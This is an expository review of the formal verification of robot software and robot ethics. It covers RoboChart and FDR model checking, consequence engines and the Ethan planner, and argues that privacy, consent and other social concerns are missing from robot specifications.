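RoboTool, the editor for RoboChart, translates the finished diagram into CSP (communicating sequential processes), a mathematical language for things that interact through events. In CSP, a → P means "do a, then behave like P". Ignoring most of the detail, the chemical detector is this process:

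Detector = walk → alarm → move → drop → Detector

The name on the right makes the process start again. The process that RoboTool generates is much longer. Each state becomes a process. These processes run in parallel and take turns using extra events for entering and leaving a state. Another process stores the variables. The translation hides the internal events, so only interactions with the platform remain visible. A proof about the visible behaviour therefore also holds for a correct program that divides the work among its components differently.

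RoboTool models time using tock-CSP, in which an event called "tock" marks the passing of one time unit. All the parallel processes must perform each tock together, so they share one clock. Waiting for 10 units becomes a sequence of ten tocks. If an action has a deadline of 5 units, the process allows up to five tocks before the action finishes and refuses any more until it does. If the action still cannot finish, time cannot pass in the model, which is called a timelock. Real time never stops, so a timelock reveals a deadline that the robot might miss. Engineers can find such deadlines by checking whether the process can ever refuse a tock.

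### Refinement and counterexamples

The model checker for these processes is FDR (Failures-Divergences Refinement). The property to check is also written as a CSP process, usually a simple and permissive one. A design refines this specification if the specification allows every behaviour of the design. FDR explores the design exhaustively, and if it finds a behaviour that the specification does not allow, it returns that behaviour as a counterexample.

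The manual illustrates this by supposing that the rover can carry only two flags. Miyazawa and colleagues wrote a specification that allows any number of walks, alarms and moves, in any order, but at most two flag drops. The detector fails the check because its loop never ends. Any counterexample must include a third drop, and performing the sequence walk, alarm, move, drop three times is enough. The designer can then add a counter or send the rover back for more flags.

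A robot that does nothing passes this comparison of event sequences, because it never drops a third flag. FDR can therefore also compare what the two processes may refuse to do. This matters for any requirement that the robot must respond, for example that it must not refuse to move after an alarm.

Miyazawa and colleagues note that refinement handles only a bounded part of LTL, and that checking whether something "eventually" happens generally requires assumptions about how soon events arrive. An engineer who has used Menghi and colleagues' patterns to write "the robot eventually returns to its charger" may therefore have to add a time limit before FDR can check it.

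### What the checks found

RoboTool automatically generates checks for deadlock (the robot can do nothing further), livelock (its software runs forever with no visible effect), timelock, nondeterminism and states that the robot can never enter. The manual describes a test of the last check, in which the detector was altered so that it never set "reached" to true. FDR correctly reported that the robot could not enter the state Flag.

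Engineers have to write the other properties themselves. In *Automatic Property Checking of Robotic Applications*, Miyazawa, Ribeiro and colleagues did this for several robots from the research literature, including a remote-controlled chemical detector that an earlier team had built. One requirement was that the detector "shall always accept a gas read", but FDR found that the model could get stuck after a single reading. When the main computer reported that the air was harmless, the state machine for the detector's lights and siren had no arrow for that message, and the whole system stopped. Arrows were missing from two other states as well. Miyazawa and colleagues point out that any simulation or program based on this model would have had the same fault.

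Another error showed up when FDR reported that the machine for detecting gas was deterministic. This looked like a good result, but the team had deliberately left the analysis algorithm unspecified, so its outcome should have been open. They had mistakenly drawn the outcome as a message the machine receives, which in effect let another component choose whether the gas was dangerous.

For an autonomous version of the detector, the team required the robot to react to each movement command before it received the next. The model failed this requirement because the main computer sent the command "resume" every time it found no gas. These commands could arrive so quickly that each one interrupted the random walk before the robot had carried it out. The designer had assumed, without stating it, that gas analysis is much slower than walking. A robot that pushes tall objects had a similar problem.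 It could stop aligning itself with an object as soon as it started, whereas the published description was based on the assumption that some time would pass first.

The timing results are the most relevant to a robot that must summon help. When the remote-controlled detector finds a dangerous gas, it turns its light red, sounds the siren, waits for a fixed period and then drops the flag before a deadline. The team proved that the flag falls within a required time of the siren, provided the waiting period and the deadline together do not exceed that time. They could not prove any limit on the time between detecting the gas and dropping the flag, because they had set no deadlines for the light and the siren. Similarly, to guarantee that ALMI calls for support within four minutes of a fall, every step between the fall and the call needs a time limit.

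The checks themselves were fast. The journal article gives these figures for four models, one of which (the alpha algorithm) keeps a swarm of robots together:

| Model | States, ignoring time | States, with time | Time to build the timed model | Longest timed check |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Remote-controlled chemical detector | 70 | 504 | 0.1 s | 0.26 s |
| Autonomous chemical detector | 47 | 83 | 1.87 s | 0.07 s |
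| Alpha algorithm | 15 | 4,427 | 4.36 s | 0.48 s |
| Object transporter | Not reported | 78 | 15.65 s | 0.09 s |

These counts are low partly because FDR merges states that make no difference to the result. In the manual's example, this reduced thousands of states to four. The counts also depend on how the engineers represent numbers. FDR needs finite sets, so by default RoboTool replaces types such as the integers with two or three sample values.

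Modelling time can greatly increase the number of states to check, because each tock can create a new one. Adding time made the alpha algorithm's model almost 300 times larger. Four minutes is 240 tocks if one tock is a second, but 2,400 if the model has to follow a control cycle of a tenth of a second, and consent that lasts for days would need far more. Engineers can choose a longer unit, but then they cannot distinguish events within it. For larger models, Miyazawa and colleagues planned to use theorem proving, in which software constructs a general proof instead of exploring states one by one.

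### Drawing the properties

A roboticist who can draw a RoboChart diagram may not be able to write CSP. RoboTool accepts a simple form of controlled English for the standard checks, such as whether a machine can deadlock, but properties specific to one robot still had to be written in CSP.

*Visual Specification of Properties for Robotic Designs* (Lindoso, Nogueira and colleagues, 2021) lets engineers draw these properties instead. The drawings are UML activity diagrams, which resemble flowcharts, with RoboChart's events and operations added. For example, an engineer could draw a path from a dangerous reading to the siren and then to the flag. A plug-in for the modelling tool Astah translates the drawing into CSP and calls FDR to check whether the RoboChart model refines the translated property, so the engineer doesn't need to know the underlying mathematics.

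In *RoboCert*, Windsor and Cavalcanti (2022) chose sequence diagrams, which show messages passing between components in order from top to bottom. Their notation also has constructs for time, so it suits requirements with deadlines.

Diagrams let more people do this kind of checking, but they don't remove the difficulty that Greenman and colleagues found with formulas. The notation determines whether a flowchart that goes from the siren to the flag allows a second gas reading in between, and the person drawing it has to know whether it does. Someone also has to interpret the result when a check fails. In 2019 this still meant reading FDR's output by hand, although each event in it corresponded to something in the diagram.

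### From models to working robots

A proof about a diagram is of limited use if a programmer then writes code that doesn't match it. Li, Ribeiro and colleagues (2024), in *Formal Design, Verification and Implementation of Robotic Controller Software via RoboChart and RoboTool*, therefore generated the code from the diagram. Their robot explores an area, avoids collisions and responds to commands. They checked its properties in the model, then ran the same generated code in a simulator and on two different physical robots. They also recorded traces from the simulations and used model checking to confirm that the RoboChart model allowed them. This is good evidence that the translation works, but it covers only the runs they recorded. They leave proving that the code generator is always correct to later work.

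Mendonça (2025), in *Investigando a corretude de um sistema robótico via RoboChart*, studied a robot that dispenses medicines at a university hospital in Recife, Brazil, using a mechanical arm and computer vision. Its software was being written separately in Python. Many of the robot's requirements were informal and ambiguous, so Mendonça expressed them as a RoboChart model and compared the Python program's behaviour with it. Larger RoboChart models took a lot of computation to check, so Mendonça modelled only the state machines for a limited part of the system, which included locating a medicine, and wrote a simpler program to compare traces. Such a comparison can reveal that the robot does something the requirements forbid, but would not by itself reveal that it stops halfway and never delivers the medicine.

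Calinescu and colleagues have since extended the approach to homes, by checking a RoboChart design for ALMI against SLEEC rules.

### Limits of a proof about a model

FDR's results hold only for the model with the values and functions that the engineers supply, and the defaults can be misleading. For the autonomous chemical detector, RoboTool's default for the function that analyses gas readings always returned "no gas". With that default, the robot never detects gas, so a requirement about what it does after detecting gas would hold automatically. An engineer who forgot to replace the default could get a clean report even though the robot's response to gas had never been checked. Miyazawa and colleagues replaced it with a function that reports gas if any sensor gives a non-zero reading.

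The model represents sensor readings only as events, and treats those events as correct. If a care robot's model has an event for "the user has fallen", FDR can prove that a call for support follows every such event. It cannot show that the camera will detect a fall behind the sofa, or that it won't classify someone doing yoga as having fallen. Engineers need to test the camera for that, and the proof is less useful if those tests are poor.

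Physics is missing for the same reason. In one model, FDR reported a timelock at the start of the random walk, because the robot had to begin walking immediately and nothing guaranteed that the hardware would accept the command. Meeting the deadline required assuming that the hardware always accepts the command and carries it out instantly. That may be reasonable for a small rover, but somebody has to check it against the actual motors. Li and colleagues likewise limited their 2024 proofs to the software, while others worked on connecting RoboChart to models of physical robots. A companion language, RoboWorld, lets engineers write assumptions about the robot's surroundings in controlled English.

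Proofs account for people slightly better, because the platform doesn't restrict when events arrive. A proof therefore covers a user who interrupts, repeats a command or changes their mind at an awkward moment, as long as the model has events for these actions, but it misses any behaviour the robot has no event for, such as looking frightened or pulling away from its arm.

FDR also checks only the properties it is given. The automatic ones apply to any machine. The specific ones in these case studies concern gas readings, commands, flags and deadlines, which the makers of a chemical detector would naturally think of. A model of the dressing assistant could pass every automatic check, with no deadlock, livelock or timelock, and still open the curtains while its user is undressed.

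## Specifying how a robot chooses the least harmful action

A requirement such as "never collide with a person" gives a robot no guidance when a collision would prevent something worse, or when every available action harms someone. Engineers have to specify how the robot compares harms in those cases. *Towards an Ethical Robot* (Winfield, Blum and Liu, 2014) proposed a component called a consequence engine, which simulates each possible next action, predicts the consequences for the robot and the people around it, and passes on only the least harmful actions. *Towards Verifiably Ethical Robot Behaviour* (Dennis, Fisher and Winfield, 2015) turned this idea into exact rules and used model checking to find out whether a program followed them.

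Winfield and colleagues give the example of a person walking towards a hole in the ground. They score each predicted outcome by its danger: 0 for safe, 4 for a low-speed collision and 10 for a fall into the hole. The robot has four possible actions:

| Robot's action | Score for robot | Score for human | Predicted result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ahead left | 0 | 10 | Robot passes the hole, human falls in |
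| Ahead | 10 | 10 | Both fall in |
| Ahead right | 4 | 4 | Robot collides with human before the hole |
| Stand still | 0 | 10 | Robot is safe, human falls in |

A robot that minimised only its own danger would go left or stand still, and the person would fall. Winfield and colleagues propose a rule under which the robot puts its own safety first only when its choice makes no difference to the person. Otherwise it takes the action least dangerous for the person, which here is going right and bumping into them.

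### The filtering rule

Dennis and colleagues extended this to any number of kinds of actor. The designer supplies a severity for each outcome and a precedence order, such as humans first and robots second. The engine then works as follows:

1. It simulates every available action and lists the outcomes for each kind of actor.
2. For the kind of actor that comes first in the order, it adds up the severities of each action's outcomes.
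3. It keeps the actions with the lowest total and discards the rest.
4. It repeats steps 2 and 3 for the next kind of actor, using only the actions that remain.

In symbols, let A be the set of actions still available and S(h, a) the total severity of action a for actors of type h. The filter for one type is

best(h, A) = {a ∈ A : S(h, a) ≤ S(h, b) for every b ∈ A}

When humans take priority over the robot, the engine selects best(robot, best(human, A)). If several actions remain, the robot's ordinary controller picks one, for example the one that brings the robot closest to its goal.

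Suppose the robot can carry on past the hole ("ahead left") or intercept the person ("ahead right"). "Ahead left" scores 10 for the human and "ahead right" scores 4, so only "ahead right" passes the first filter. The engine doesn't need to compare the robot's own scores, 0 and 4. If the designer puts robots first, the engine compares those scores first and keeps only "ahead left", so the robot lets the person fall. With all four actions available, the reversed order leaves "ahead left" and "stand still", which are equally safe for the robot and equally bad for the human.

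Because each filter permanently discards actions, no advantage to the robot can make up for even a slightly worse outcome for a human. The robots in the 2014 experiments instead used a weighted sum, in which a large enough advantage can outweigh a harm. Dennis and colleagues point out that suitable weights can prevent this, and that the 2014 team had chosen such weights.

### Trials with small robots

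Winfield and colleagues tested the engine on small wheeled robots called e-pucks. Robot A had the engine, and robot H stood in for the human. Robot H drove straight ahead and swerved around obstacles, but it could not detect the hole, a virtual square 60 cm wide. A motion-tracking system supplied the robots' positions, and a laptop ran the engine twice a second, each time simulating about 30 possible actions over the next ten seconds.

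When A was alone, it always avoided the hole. When H was heading for the hole, A left its route and drove at H, which triggered H's obstacle avoidance and made H turn away. A then continued to its goal. This worked in every run, but it relied on H swerving predictably. A person might stop, push back or stumble instead.

In the third trial, two robots acting as humans approached the hole from the same distance. A saved at least one of them in 19 of 33 runs (about 58%) and both in 3 (9%). In one failure, the engine favoured neither, and A tried to reach both and missed them. A's successes depended on noise, because small differences in starting time or position sometimes made the engine detect danger to one robot first, and A went to that one.

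Winfield and colleagues could easily have added a tie-breaking rule, but they left it out because they thought such a rule needed ethical rather than engineering grounds. Without one, robot A saved nobody in 14 runs, and choosing at random might have saved someone in many of them.

### Model checking on a grid

Dennis and colleagues rebuilt the experiment in software to check every possible run. Their model checker, AJPF, examines all the executions of an actual Java program, so it doesn't need a separate model like those engineers draw in RoboChart. But it needs a finite number of states, so they replaced the arena with a five-by-five grid. The hole was in the centre, and the robot and two humans started in a column along one side. In each step, the robot could move to any square, and each human had a 50% chance of moving towards the hole.

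AJPF proved that the robot always reached its goal, but not that the humans never fell. It did prove, for both humans, that if the robot detected that a person was in danger and had a safe path to them, that person never fell. The team then exported the program to PRISM, a model checker that calculates probabilities. Human 1 never fell, but human 2 fell with a probability of 0.71875.

The difference comes from the robot's first move. It cannot reach its goal in one step, so it goes to the far corner, the closest square to the goal that it can reach safely. Neither human has moved yet, so the engine detects no danger. But the robot moves only in straight lines, and from the corner the hole lies between it and human 2. If human 2 then steps up to the edge, the robot would fall in before reaching them. Dennis and colleagues note that the result would have been different if the robot had picked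 at random among equally close squares.

The narrower property still holds for human 2, because the robot has no safe path in any run where human 2 falls. Someone who read only that property could easily think human 2 was well protected. We can infer little about physical robots from the figure of 0.71875, because the simulated robot could cross the whole grid in a single step.

### Checking the engine by itself

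Results from the grid depend on its layout, so Dennis and colleagues also checked the engine without a grid. They gave it four abstract actions, each of which could have any combination of four outcomes: the human falls, the robot falls, the human has a collision, or the robot has a collision. That makes 16 combinations for each action and 2¹⁶, or 65,536, for all four actions together, and AJPF explored them all.

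It proved that the engine only selects an action that lets the human fall if every alternative does too. The engine only selects an action that makes the robot fall if, under every alternative, the robot or the human falls or the human is in a collision. These are the priorities the team intended.

However, the proof covers only one human fall and one human collision per action, whereas the filtering rule adds severities across all the people affected. Dennis and colleagues chose addition to minimise the number of people harmed. They don't discuss what happens when many people suffer a minor harm, but their definitions determine the result. Suppose the robot must either bump into three people or let one person fall. The collisions total 3 × 4 = 12 and the fall scores 10, so the engine lets the person fall, although the alternative involved no fall.

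This contradicts the proved property, but the test could not have revealed it. In the test, an action without a human fall scored at most 4 for humans, which is less than 10. The problem could not arise on the grid either, because two collisions score only 8. Three identical outcomes count three times in this calculation because the paper defines the simulator's output as a list. If a programmer stored the outcomes as a set, the three collisions would merge into one, and the engine would score three injured people the same as one.

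If at most n people can be involved and each collides at most once, a designer can avoid the problem by giving a fall a severity of more than 4n. The robot could also compare the number of falls first and use collisions only to break ties. *Uncertain Machine Ethics Planning* (Kolker, Fraga Pereira and colleagues, 2025) describes the same difficulty with other numbers. If an injury counts as −10 and a death as −100, ten injuries are as bad as a death, which the paper says is counterintuitive. Some people might accept that trade if the injuries were severe, but in the 2014 example 4 meant "probably low-risk" and 10 meant fatal.

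### Limits of the engine

Dennis and colleagues acknowledge several limits. An outcome has the same severity in every context, which they consider too simple for many situations, including homes where privacy competes with a duty to report. The precedence order also allows no exceptions. A designer might let a robot move slightly too close to a person to avoid being destroyed, but the language cannot express this exception.

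The engine evaluates only one action ahead, so it cannot detect when a harmless move will leave the robot with only harmful ones, as the first move on the grid does. Kolker and colleagues instead plan over sequences of actions. In their test case, a diabetic man called Hal has lost his insulin and can wait for a delivery or steal his neighbour's supply. If he waits, he has a 40% chance of surviving each hour, and the delivery is two hours away. Planning one step ahead would put his chance of survival at 40%, but his chance of surviving until the delivery is 16%. *Mechanical Conscience* (2026) proposes judging a robot's whole course of behaviour and keeping a running total of how far it departs from what is acceptable.

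The engine also depends on the accuracy of its simulator. In the e-puck trials, the simulator assumed that H would continue in a straight line. H's path was not exactly straight, but the engine corrected the error by starting again every half second. The team had programmed the arena into the simulator in advance, so A could not have responded to a change in its surroundings. Dennis and Fisher (2018), in *Practical Challenges in Explicit Ethical Machine Reasoning*, observe that simulation can predict collisions but is not an effective way to establish risks to a person's free will and autonomy. They add that a later version of the engine, on humanoid Nao robots, evaluated only a limited set of options from the underlying controller. An engine like this can't select a rescue that isn't among those options.

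Finally, somebody else has to decide the severities and the precedence order. *A Real-Time Neuro-Symbolic Ethical Governor for Safe Decision Control* (Aueawatthanaphisut and Aueawatthanaphisut, 2026) replaced hand-set severities with a small language model trained on descriptions of acceptable and unacceptable actions. The model estimates the risk from a description of the robot's task, and the robot arm moves to a safe pose if the risk is too high. The model classified about 73% of the descriptions correctly but missed 419 of the 1,285 unacceptable ones, which is far too many for a safety filter. A fixed safe pose is also a poor default when inaction does harm, as in the example of the hole, where standing still lets the person fall.

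### Choosing the least unethical plan

In *Formal verification of ethical choices in autonomous systems*, Dennis, Fisher and colleagues (2016) dealt with whole plans instead of single actions. They assumed that engineers had already verified the robot's normal plans, and asked what it should do when none of them works. In that case, a separate planner proposes new plans and labels each with the ethical principles it might violate. A program called Ethan then compares the labels and selects a plan.

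The designer gives Ethan an ethical policy, which is a finite set of principles ranked by how unethical it is to violate them. Dennis, Fisher and colleagues, in *Ethical Choice in Unforeseen Circumstances*, an earlier conference paper, used this method in three emergencies involving an unmanned aircraft. In one, the aircraft is low on fuel and cannot find a safe place to land. Higher ranks are worse:

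| Landing site | Concerns the plan violates, with ranks |
|---|---|
| Field with power lines | Critical infrastructure (4), objects on the ground (3), low-flying rule (2), own aircraft (1) |
| Field with people | People (5), low-flying rule (2) |
| Empty public road | Critical infrastructure (4), low-flying rule (2) |

Ethan compares the gravest violations first and considers lower-ranked ones only to break ties. It rejects the field with people because that plan involves a rank 5 violation. The other two plans tie at rank 4, and Ethan chooses the road because the power lines also involve a rank 3 violation.

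Comparing the gravest violations first avoids the problem with adding severities. If Ethan added the ranks, the field with power lines would score 10 and the field with people 7, so an aircraft that couldn't use the road would land among the people. With Ethan's comparison, it lands in the field with power lines. But Ethan checks only whether a plan violates a concern, not to what degree, so it treats a plan that endangers one person the same as one that endangers fifty.

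Unlike the consequence engine's severities, the policy can also vary with context, with a separate list of concerns for each phase of flight. Dennis and colleagues assumed that the designer knows every context in advance and that only one applies at a time. If two overlap, the policy might not rank one context's concerns against the other's, leaving Ethan with no basis for choosing.

AJPF verified Ethan in an emergency where another aircraft approaches head-on. The Rules of the Air require a right turn, but the intruder keeps coming. Ethan then turns left, which breaks a rule of rank 2, and when the intruder matches that turn too, Ethan returns to base. AJPF examined every order in which the plans might succeed or fail, and proved that whenever Ethan chose a plan that violated a concern, every untried alternative violated one at least as serious. Each property took less than half a minute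 to check. According to the 2016 article, the program chooses the most ethical plan only "to the best of its beliefs", so Ethan does not account for a risk that the planner fails to label.

A proof of this kind also takes the ranking as given. In the third emergency, the unmanned aircraft's brakes fail on the runway. It can turn left into the runway lights, turn right towards a member of staff, or continue towards a manned aircraft. The text of the 2013 conference paper ranks hitting the manned aircraft as the worst outcome (rank 4) and damage to the unmanned one as the least serious (rank 1), so the unmanned aircraft turns left. The printed code swaps these two ranks, and under the paper's own definition it would send the unmanned aircraft straight at the manned one. This is probably a slip in the listing, but a check that Ethan follows its ranking would not catch it.

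Dennis and Fisher (2024), in *Specifying Agent Ethics (Blue Sky Ideas)*, distinguish between checking that a program correctly applies its ethical theory and checking that its designers have given it the right rules. Designers can test the rules by deciding in advance what should happen in particular scenarios. For example, a smart home should evacuate people whenever there is a fire. The one in the paper followed the doctrine of double effect, which forbids using a bad consequence as the means to a good one. Its designers had given "lights on" a value of −1, because lights use electricity, and "people are safe" a value of 10. At night people could not find their way out without lights, so turning on the lights counted as a bad means to a good end, and the system ruled out the evacuation.

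The program had applied the doctrine correctly, and Dennis and Fisher think many people would have approved the model without noticing the problem. The system's designers could not at first agree on a solution. They now lean towards treating the use of electricity as a later consequence of the lights being on, rather than as part of the means of escape.

### Risk as a matter of degree

The engine and Ethan both sort outcomes into fixed categories. Dyoub and Lisi (2025), in *A Fuzzy Approach to the Specification, Verification and Validation*, used fuzzy logic, in which a statement such as "the illness is severe" can be true to a degree between 0 and 1. Their example is a care robot whose patient, a competent adult, refuses medicine. From the severity of the illness and the patient's mental condition, the robot estimates the risk of physical harm as low, medium or high. It then accepts the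 refusal, tries again later or tries again at once:

| Severity of illness | Mental condition good | Average | Bad |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low | Accept | Accept | Accept |
| Medium | Accept | Try later | Try now |
| High | Try later | Try now | Try now |

To verify the rules, Dyoub and Lisi translated them into a Petri net, a diagram in which markers move between statements as rules apply. They traced every path through it and found no missing, contradictory, circular or redundant rules.

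They then compared the robot's rules with a reference version drawn up with medical experts, which also considered the long-term consequences of missing the medicine. In the expert version, the robot accepts a refusal only if both the risk and the long-term consequences are low.

After adding the missing factor, Dyoub and Lisi tested the rules' truth values. The truth value of a rule's conclusion is the lowest truth value among its conditions multiplied by the rule's certainty. In the first test, "severe illness" had a truth value of 0.9 and "bad mental condition" had 0.8. The rule's certainty was 0.9, so "high risk" had a truth value of 0.8 × 0.9 = 0.72, just above the experts' threshold of 0.7. In the second test, "try again later" had a truth value of 0.64 and failed.

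The second result should have been lower still. The conclusion depends on two successive rules, each with a certainty of 0.8, but the published calculation applies only the first. Applying both gives 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8, or about 0.51. Even if every condition were completely true, the result could not exceed 0.64, so no patient could pass this test unless the certainties or the threshold were changed.

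Dyoub and Lisi had programmed only the part that estimates risk, and they were still looking for tools to automate the checks. Their risk score covers only physical harm, so it does not separately count the patient's right to refuse. Under the expert version, the robot will ask again when the long-term consequences are medium or high, even if the patient is thinking clearly and the illness is mild.

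## Finding what a specification leaves out: social, legal, ethical, empathetic and cultural concerns

A carer who helps someone get dressed usually asks permission, closes the curtains and makes sure the room is warm enough. Townsend and colleagues regard these steps as part of the job, and nobody has to write them down for a human carer. Nothing like them appears in the patterns for patrolling a building, the RoboChart models of gas detectors or the experiments with a robot and a hole. In 2022, Townsend and colleagues wrote that the inclusion of properties that address social, legal, ethical, empathetic and cultural (SLEEC) concerns "has been limited to date".

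They offered no survey or citation to support this. In the sentence before it, they cited four works as evidence that specifying trustworthy robot behaviour is difficult: the patterns of Menghi and colleagues, the consequence engine of Dennis and colleagues, the RoboChart manual and the property diagrams of Lindoso and colleagues. The claim about SLEEC concerns also fits one of these badly, because Dennis and colleagues wrote about ethics and began by stating that autonomous systems must conform to legal and ethical specifications.

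"Limited" could mean that the existing notations cannot express SLEEC concerns, or that people who used them rarely tried to. One way to find out is to take a rule that any carer would recognise, "close the curtains before dressing the user", and write it in each notation.

### The curtains rule in three notations

Among the patterns of Menghi and colleagues, the closest is Past Avoidance, which keeps a robot out of a place until something happens. The dressing assistant operates the curtains through the home automation system, so it could close them from the hall, and the pattern would work unchanged as (¬bedroom) U curtainsClosed. But this would also stop the robot from bringing the user a glass of water. To forbid only the dressing, the engineer has to put an action where the pattern has a place:

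(¬dressing) U curtainsClosed

LTL allows this, but the formula protects the user only once. After the curtains have closed for the first time, the formula is satisfied for good, and the robot may dress the user with the curtains open the next morning. A better version is

G(dressing → curtainsClosed)

which applies every day and keeps the curtains closed until the dressing is finished. It has the same form as the Instantaneous Reaction pattern. Menghi and colleagues define the second part of that pattern as something the robot does or a place where it is, whereas closed curtains are a condition of the room, so this version also needs a small extension.

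In RoboChart, the engineer would add an operation for closing the curtains and a variable that records whether they are closed. The arrow from a state called Preparing to a state called Dressing would then carry the condition "curtainsClosed". The machine evaluates this condition only when it is about to follow the arrow, so it would carry on if a visitor opened the curtains halfway through. A second arrow, from Dressing to a state called Paused, would deal with that. To check the order of events with FDR, the engineer could write this specification in CSP, where □ means a choice:

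Open = closed → Closed

Closed = (opened → Open) □ (dress → Closed)

If the process starts as Open, it allows the event "dress" only while the curtains are closed. If the engineer forgot the condition on the arrow, FDR could return the single event "dress" as a counterexample.

The consequence engine needs a new outcome, which a designer could call "exposed to view" and give a severity of 2 (half that of a collision). The simulator would predict this outcome whenever the user would be undressed with the curtains open. The engine would then reject dressing the user with the curtains open, because closing them scores 0. Waiting also scores 0, so the engine would rank it equally with closing the curtains. The robot's ordinary controller would have to count closing the curtains as progress towards its goal. The controller in the grid experiment could not do this, because it measured progress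 by distance.

If the curtains jam, the LTL formula and the RoboChart condition would both leave the user undressed. The engine will instead dress the user with the curtains open if the designer has given "cold" a severity of 3, because dressing with the curtains open has a severity of only 2. The user may well want this, but it depends on two numbers somebody chose in advance.

All three notations can therefore express the rule with small additions, so limits in the notations do not explain why such rules are missing. The curtains rule is an easy test, though, because somebody has already turned privacy into a physical condition that the robot can control. None of the notations could express "treat the user with compassion" until somebody did the same for compassion. The robot must also be able to tell whether the condition holds, and Townsend and colleagues do not specify how the dressing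 assistant would know that the curtains had closed.

### What the surveys counted

Two surveys cover research on formally specifying and verifying robots. Luckcuck, Farrell and colleagues (2018), in *Formal Specification and Verification of Autonomous Robotic Systems*, examined 156 papers published since 2007 and judged 63 to be in scope. They briefly describe each paper's case study, and only one description, of a robot that tries to stop humans from falling down a hole, mentions ethics. A second paper also dealt with ethics, but its description lists the three aircraft emergencies in which Dennis, Fisher and others tested Ethan without mentioning the subject. The total is therefore at least two of the 63 papers (3%).

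The true number could be higher. Some of the other papers concerned a robotic assistant in a house, a smart home for assisted living and surgical robots, and the brief descriptions of these papers don't show whether the properties they covered included privacy or consent. But Luckcuck and colleagues describe the properties in their scope as mainly functional, such as safety, security, reliability and efficiency. They also excluded detailed models of human behaviour because they considered these beyond the formal methods of the time.

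Azaiez, Anisi and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting Formal Methods for Autonomous Robots*, extended the period to 2024 and searched more widely, narrowing 20,764 search results to 181 papers. Model checking appeared in 130 of these, and 90 expressed their properties in temporal logic. They examined which methods researchers used, how machine learning had affected them and how the field had changed. They did not classify the properties by subject, so a rule about walls and a rule about consent would count equally. Deontic logic, which deals with obligation and permission, has no category of its own, so any papers using it would presumably be among the 17 grouped under "other logics".

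Better figures exist for software engineering in general. *A Study on the Prevalence of Human Values in Software Engineering Publications* (2019), by Perera, Mougouei and colleagues, classified all 1,350 full research papers published between 2015 and 2018 in selected tracks of two leading conferences and two leading journals. It used a list of 58 values in ten categories from the psychologist Shalom Schwartz. Two of seven raters read each paper's title, abstract and keywords, and counted the paper only if its main contribution was to define, measure, deliver or otherwise handle a value in software.

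By this test, 216 papers (16%) were about human values. The raters agreed on a category for 195 of them:

| Category of value | Share of the 195 papers |
|---|---|
| Security | 41% |
| Benevolence (the welfare of people one often meets) | 20% |
| Universalism (the welfare of all people and of nature) | 16% |
| Values in general | 8% |
| Self-direction, achievement, power and conformity together | About 15% |
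| Tradition, stimulation and hedonism | None |

Security was already an established concern in software engineering. Excluding the 80 papers on security, only 136 (10%) of the 1,350 papers were about values. The proportion of papers about values showed no clear trend over the four years.

Schwartz places privacy under self-direction, with freedom and independence, but the raters, most of whom were software engineers, put 12 papers on privacy under security. Perera and colleagues wondered whether software engineers understand values differently from social scientists. A team that thinks of privacy as data security may encrypt the dressing assistant's video but overlook whether the curtains are closed while the user is dressing.

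The research that did address values was scattered. *Operationalizing Human Values in Software Engineering* (2021) identified 51 studies of how to build values into software, from 78 institutions in 22 countries. Seventy-one of the institutions had contributed to only one study, and no author had written more than two. Research on social robots was plentiful. *Auditing LLM-Governed Social Robots with Culture-Specific Moral Gradients* (2026) describes a search that found 118 literature reviews on social robots from 2014 to 2024. Luckcuck and colleagues found fewer individual papers than that on formally specifying and verifying robots of any kind. The search doesn't show how many of the reviews concerned norms, but it suggests that researchers interested in how robots should behave around people mostly worked outside formal specification.

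These are all counts of published research. They reveal little about the requirements that companies write for their own robots.

### Why the rules are missing

The best-documented reason is the way researchers collected their examples. Menghi and colleagues considered only papers whose titles suggested robot movement, and took from them only requirements that concerned movement. A rule about asking permission could therefore be included only if it also concerned movement. This was sensible for a catalogue of movement patterns, but it means that the lack of privacy requirements in the catalogue is not evidence that roboticists had ignored privacy.

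Patterns can also hide norms that are present. One of the space-robot requirements that Etumi and colleagues collected is for Astrobee, which shows a blue light to tell the space station's crew that its microphone is on. This is a rule about being open with people whom the robot is recording. Etumi and colleagues classified it by its logical form, in which something must always hold during a certain mode, as an instance of the pattern "Modal Maintain Safe Space". A norm may not need a new pattern, but someone who searches a catalogue for transparency or privacy won't find this rule. The papers that Azaiez and colleagues counted could contain similar rules.

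Researchers often did not consult the people who might have suggested such rules. Menghi and colleagues asked experts in the field which publications to search, and wrote their five scenarios with two robotics companies. In describing their method, they mention no carers, lawyers or people who would live with the robots. Townsend and colleagues give an example of what this can leave out. There is good reason for the dressing assistant to call its support staff by voice only, because the user may be half dressed, but an engineer might assume that it should call by video, which conveys more information. Carers would probably have supplied more such rules if researchers had asked them.

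Even when people raise a concern, it may be too abstract to check. Model checking needs statements that are definitely true or false in each state, such as "the curtains are closed", and "the robot respects the user's dignity" is not such a statement. Perera and colleagues' study shows how hard it is to define values precisely. In a pilot, the raters could connect almost any paper with being helpful or wise, because all research tries to advance knowledge, so they had to adopt a stricter definition. In the main study, even after discussing their disagreements, they agreed on the specific value for only 115 of the 216 relevant papers.

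Somebody must therefore choose a concrete proxy for each principle, such as asking for assent for autonomy. Townsend and colleagues warn that such rules capture only part of the principle. A proof that the curtains are always closed during dressing would not show that the robot respects the user's privacy in other ways.

Exceptions are another obstacle. The formula G(dressing → curtainsClosed) applies during a fire, and also when the window faces a walled garden and the user would like some sun. An engineer can allow for both:

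G(dressing → (curtainsClosed ∨ emergency ∨ userPrefersOpen))

Here ∨ means "or". But somebody has to think of each exception, and each one gives the robot something else to detect. Townsend and colleagues share the philosopher John Horty's doubt that anyone could write a rule with all its exceptions. Even if someone could, the rule would be too long to learn or use. Properties such as freedom from deadlock need no such list, which may help to explain why verification researchers preferred them, though this is a guess.

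Dennis and Fisher point out that there is also no consensus on which moral values are most important or how to decide between competing ethical rules. They treat these as philosophical challenges and concentrate on the practical problems that would remain if somebody solved them. This is a reasonable division of labour, but engineers have no rules to implement until somebody answers the philosophical questions. Townsend and colleagues expect that the people involved will sometimes fail to agree, and think a team should then identify the disagreement and decide how to proceed despite it.

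A robot's ability to sense limits what engineers can specify, because a rule about a user's distress is useless if the robot cannot detect distress. Dennis and Fisher found that systems for ethical reasoning either had very simple ways of gathering evidence or relied on an "oracle", a component that supplied the facts. They thought that simulating how information flows might reveal privacy risks on social media, but would probably not be enough for a small group such as a family and its health workers. Who is allowed to know about a patient's illness depends on relationships that a robot cannot easily observe.

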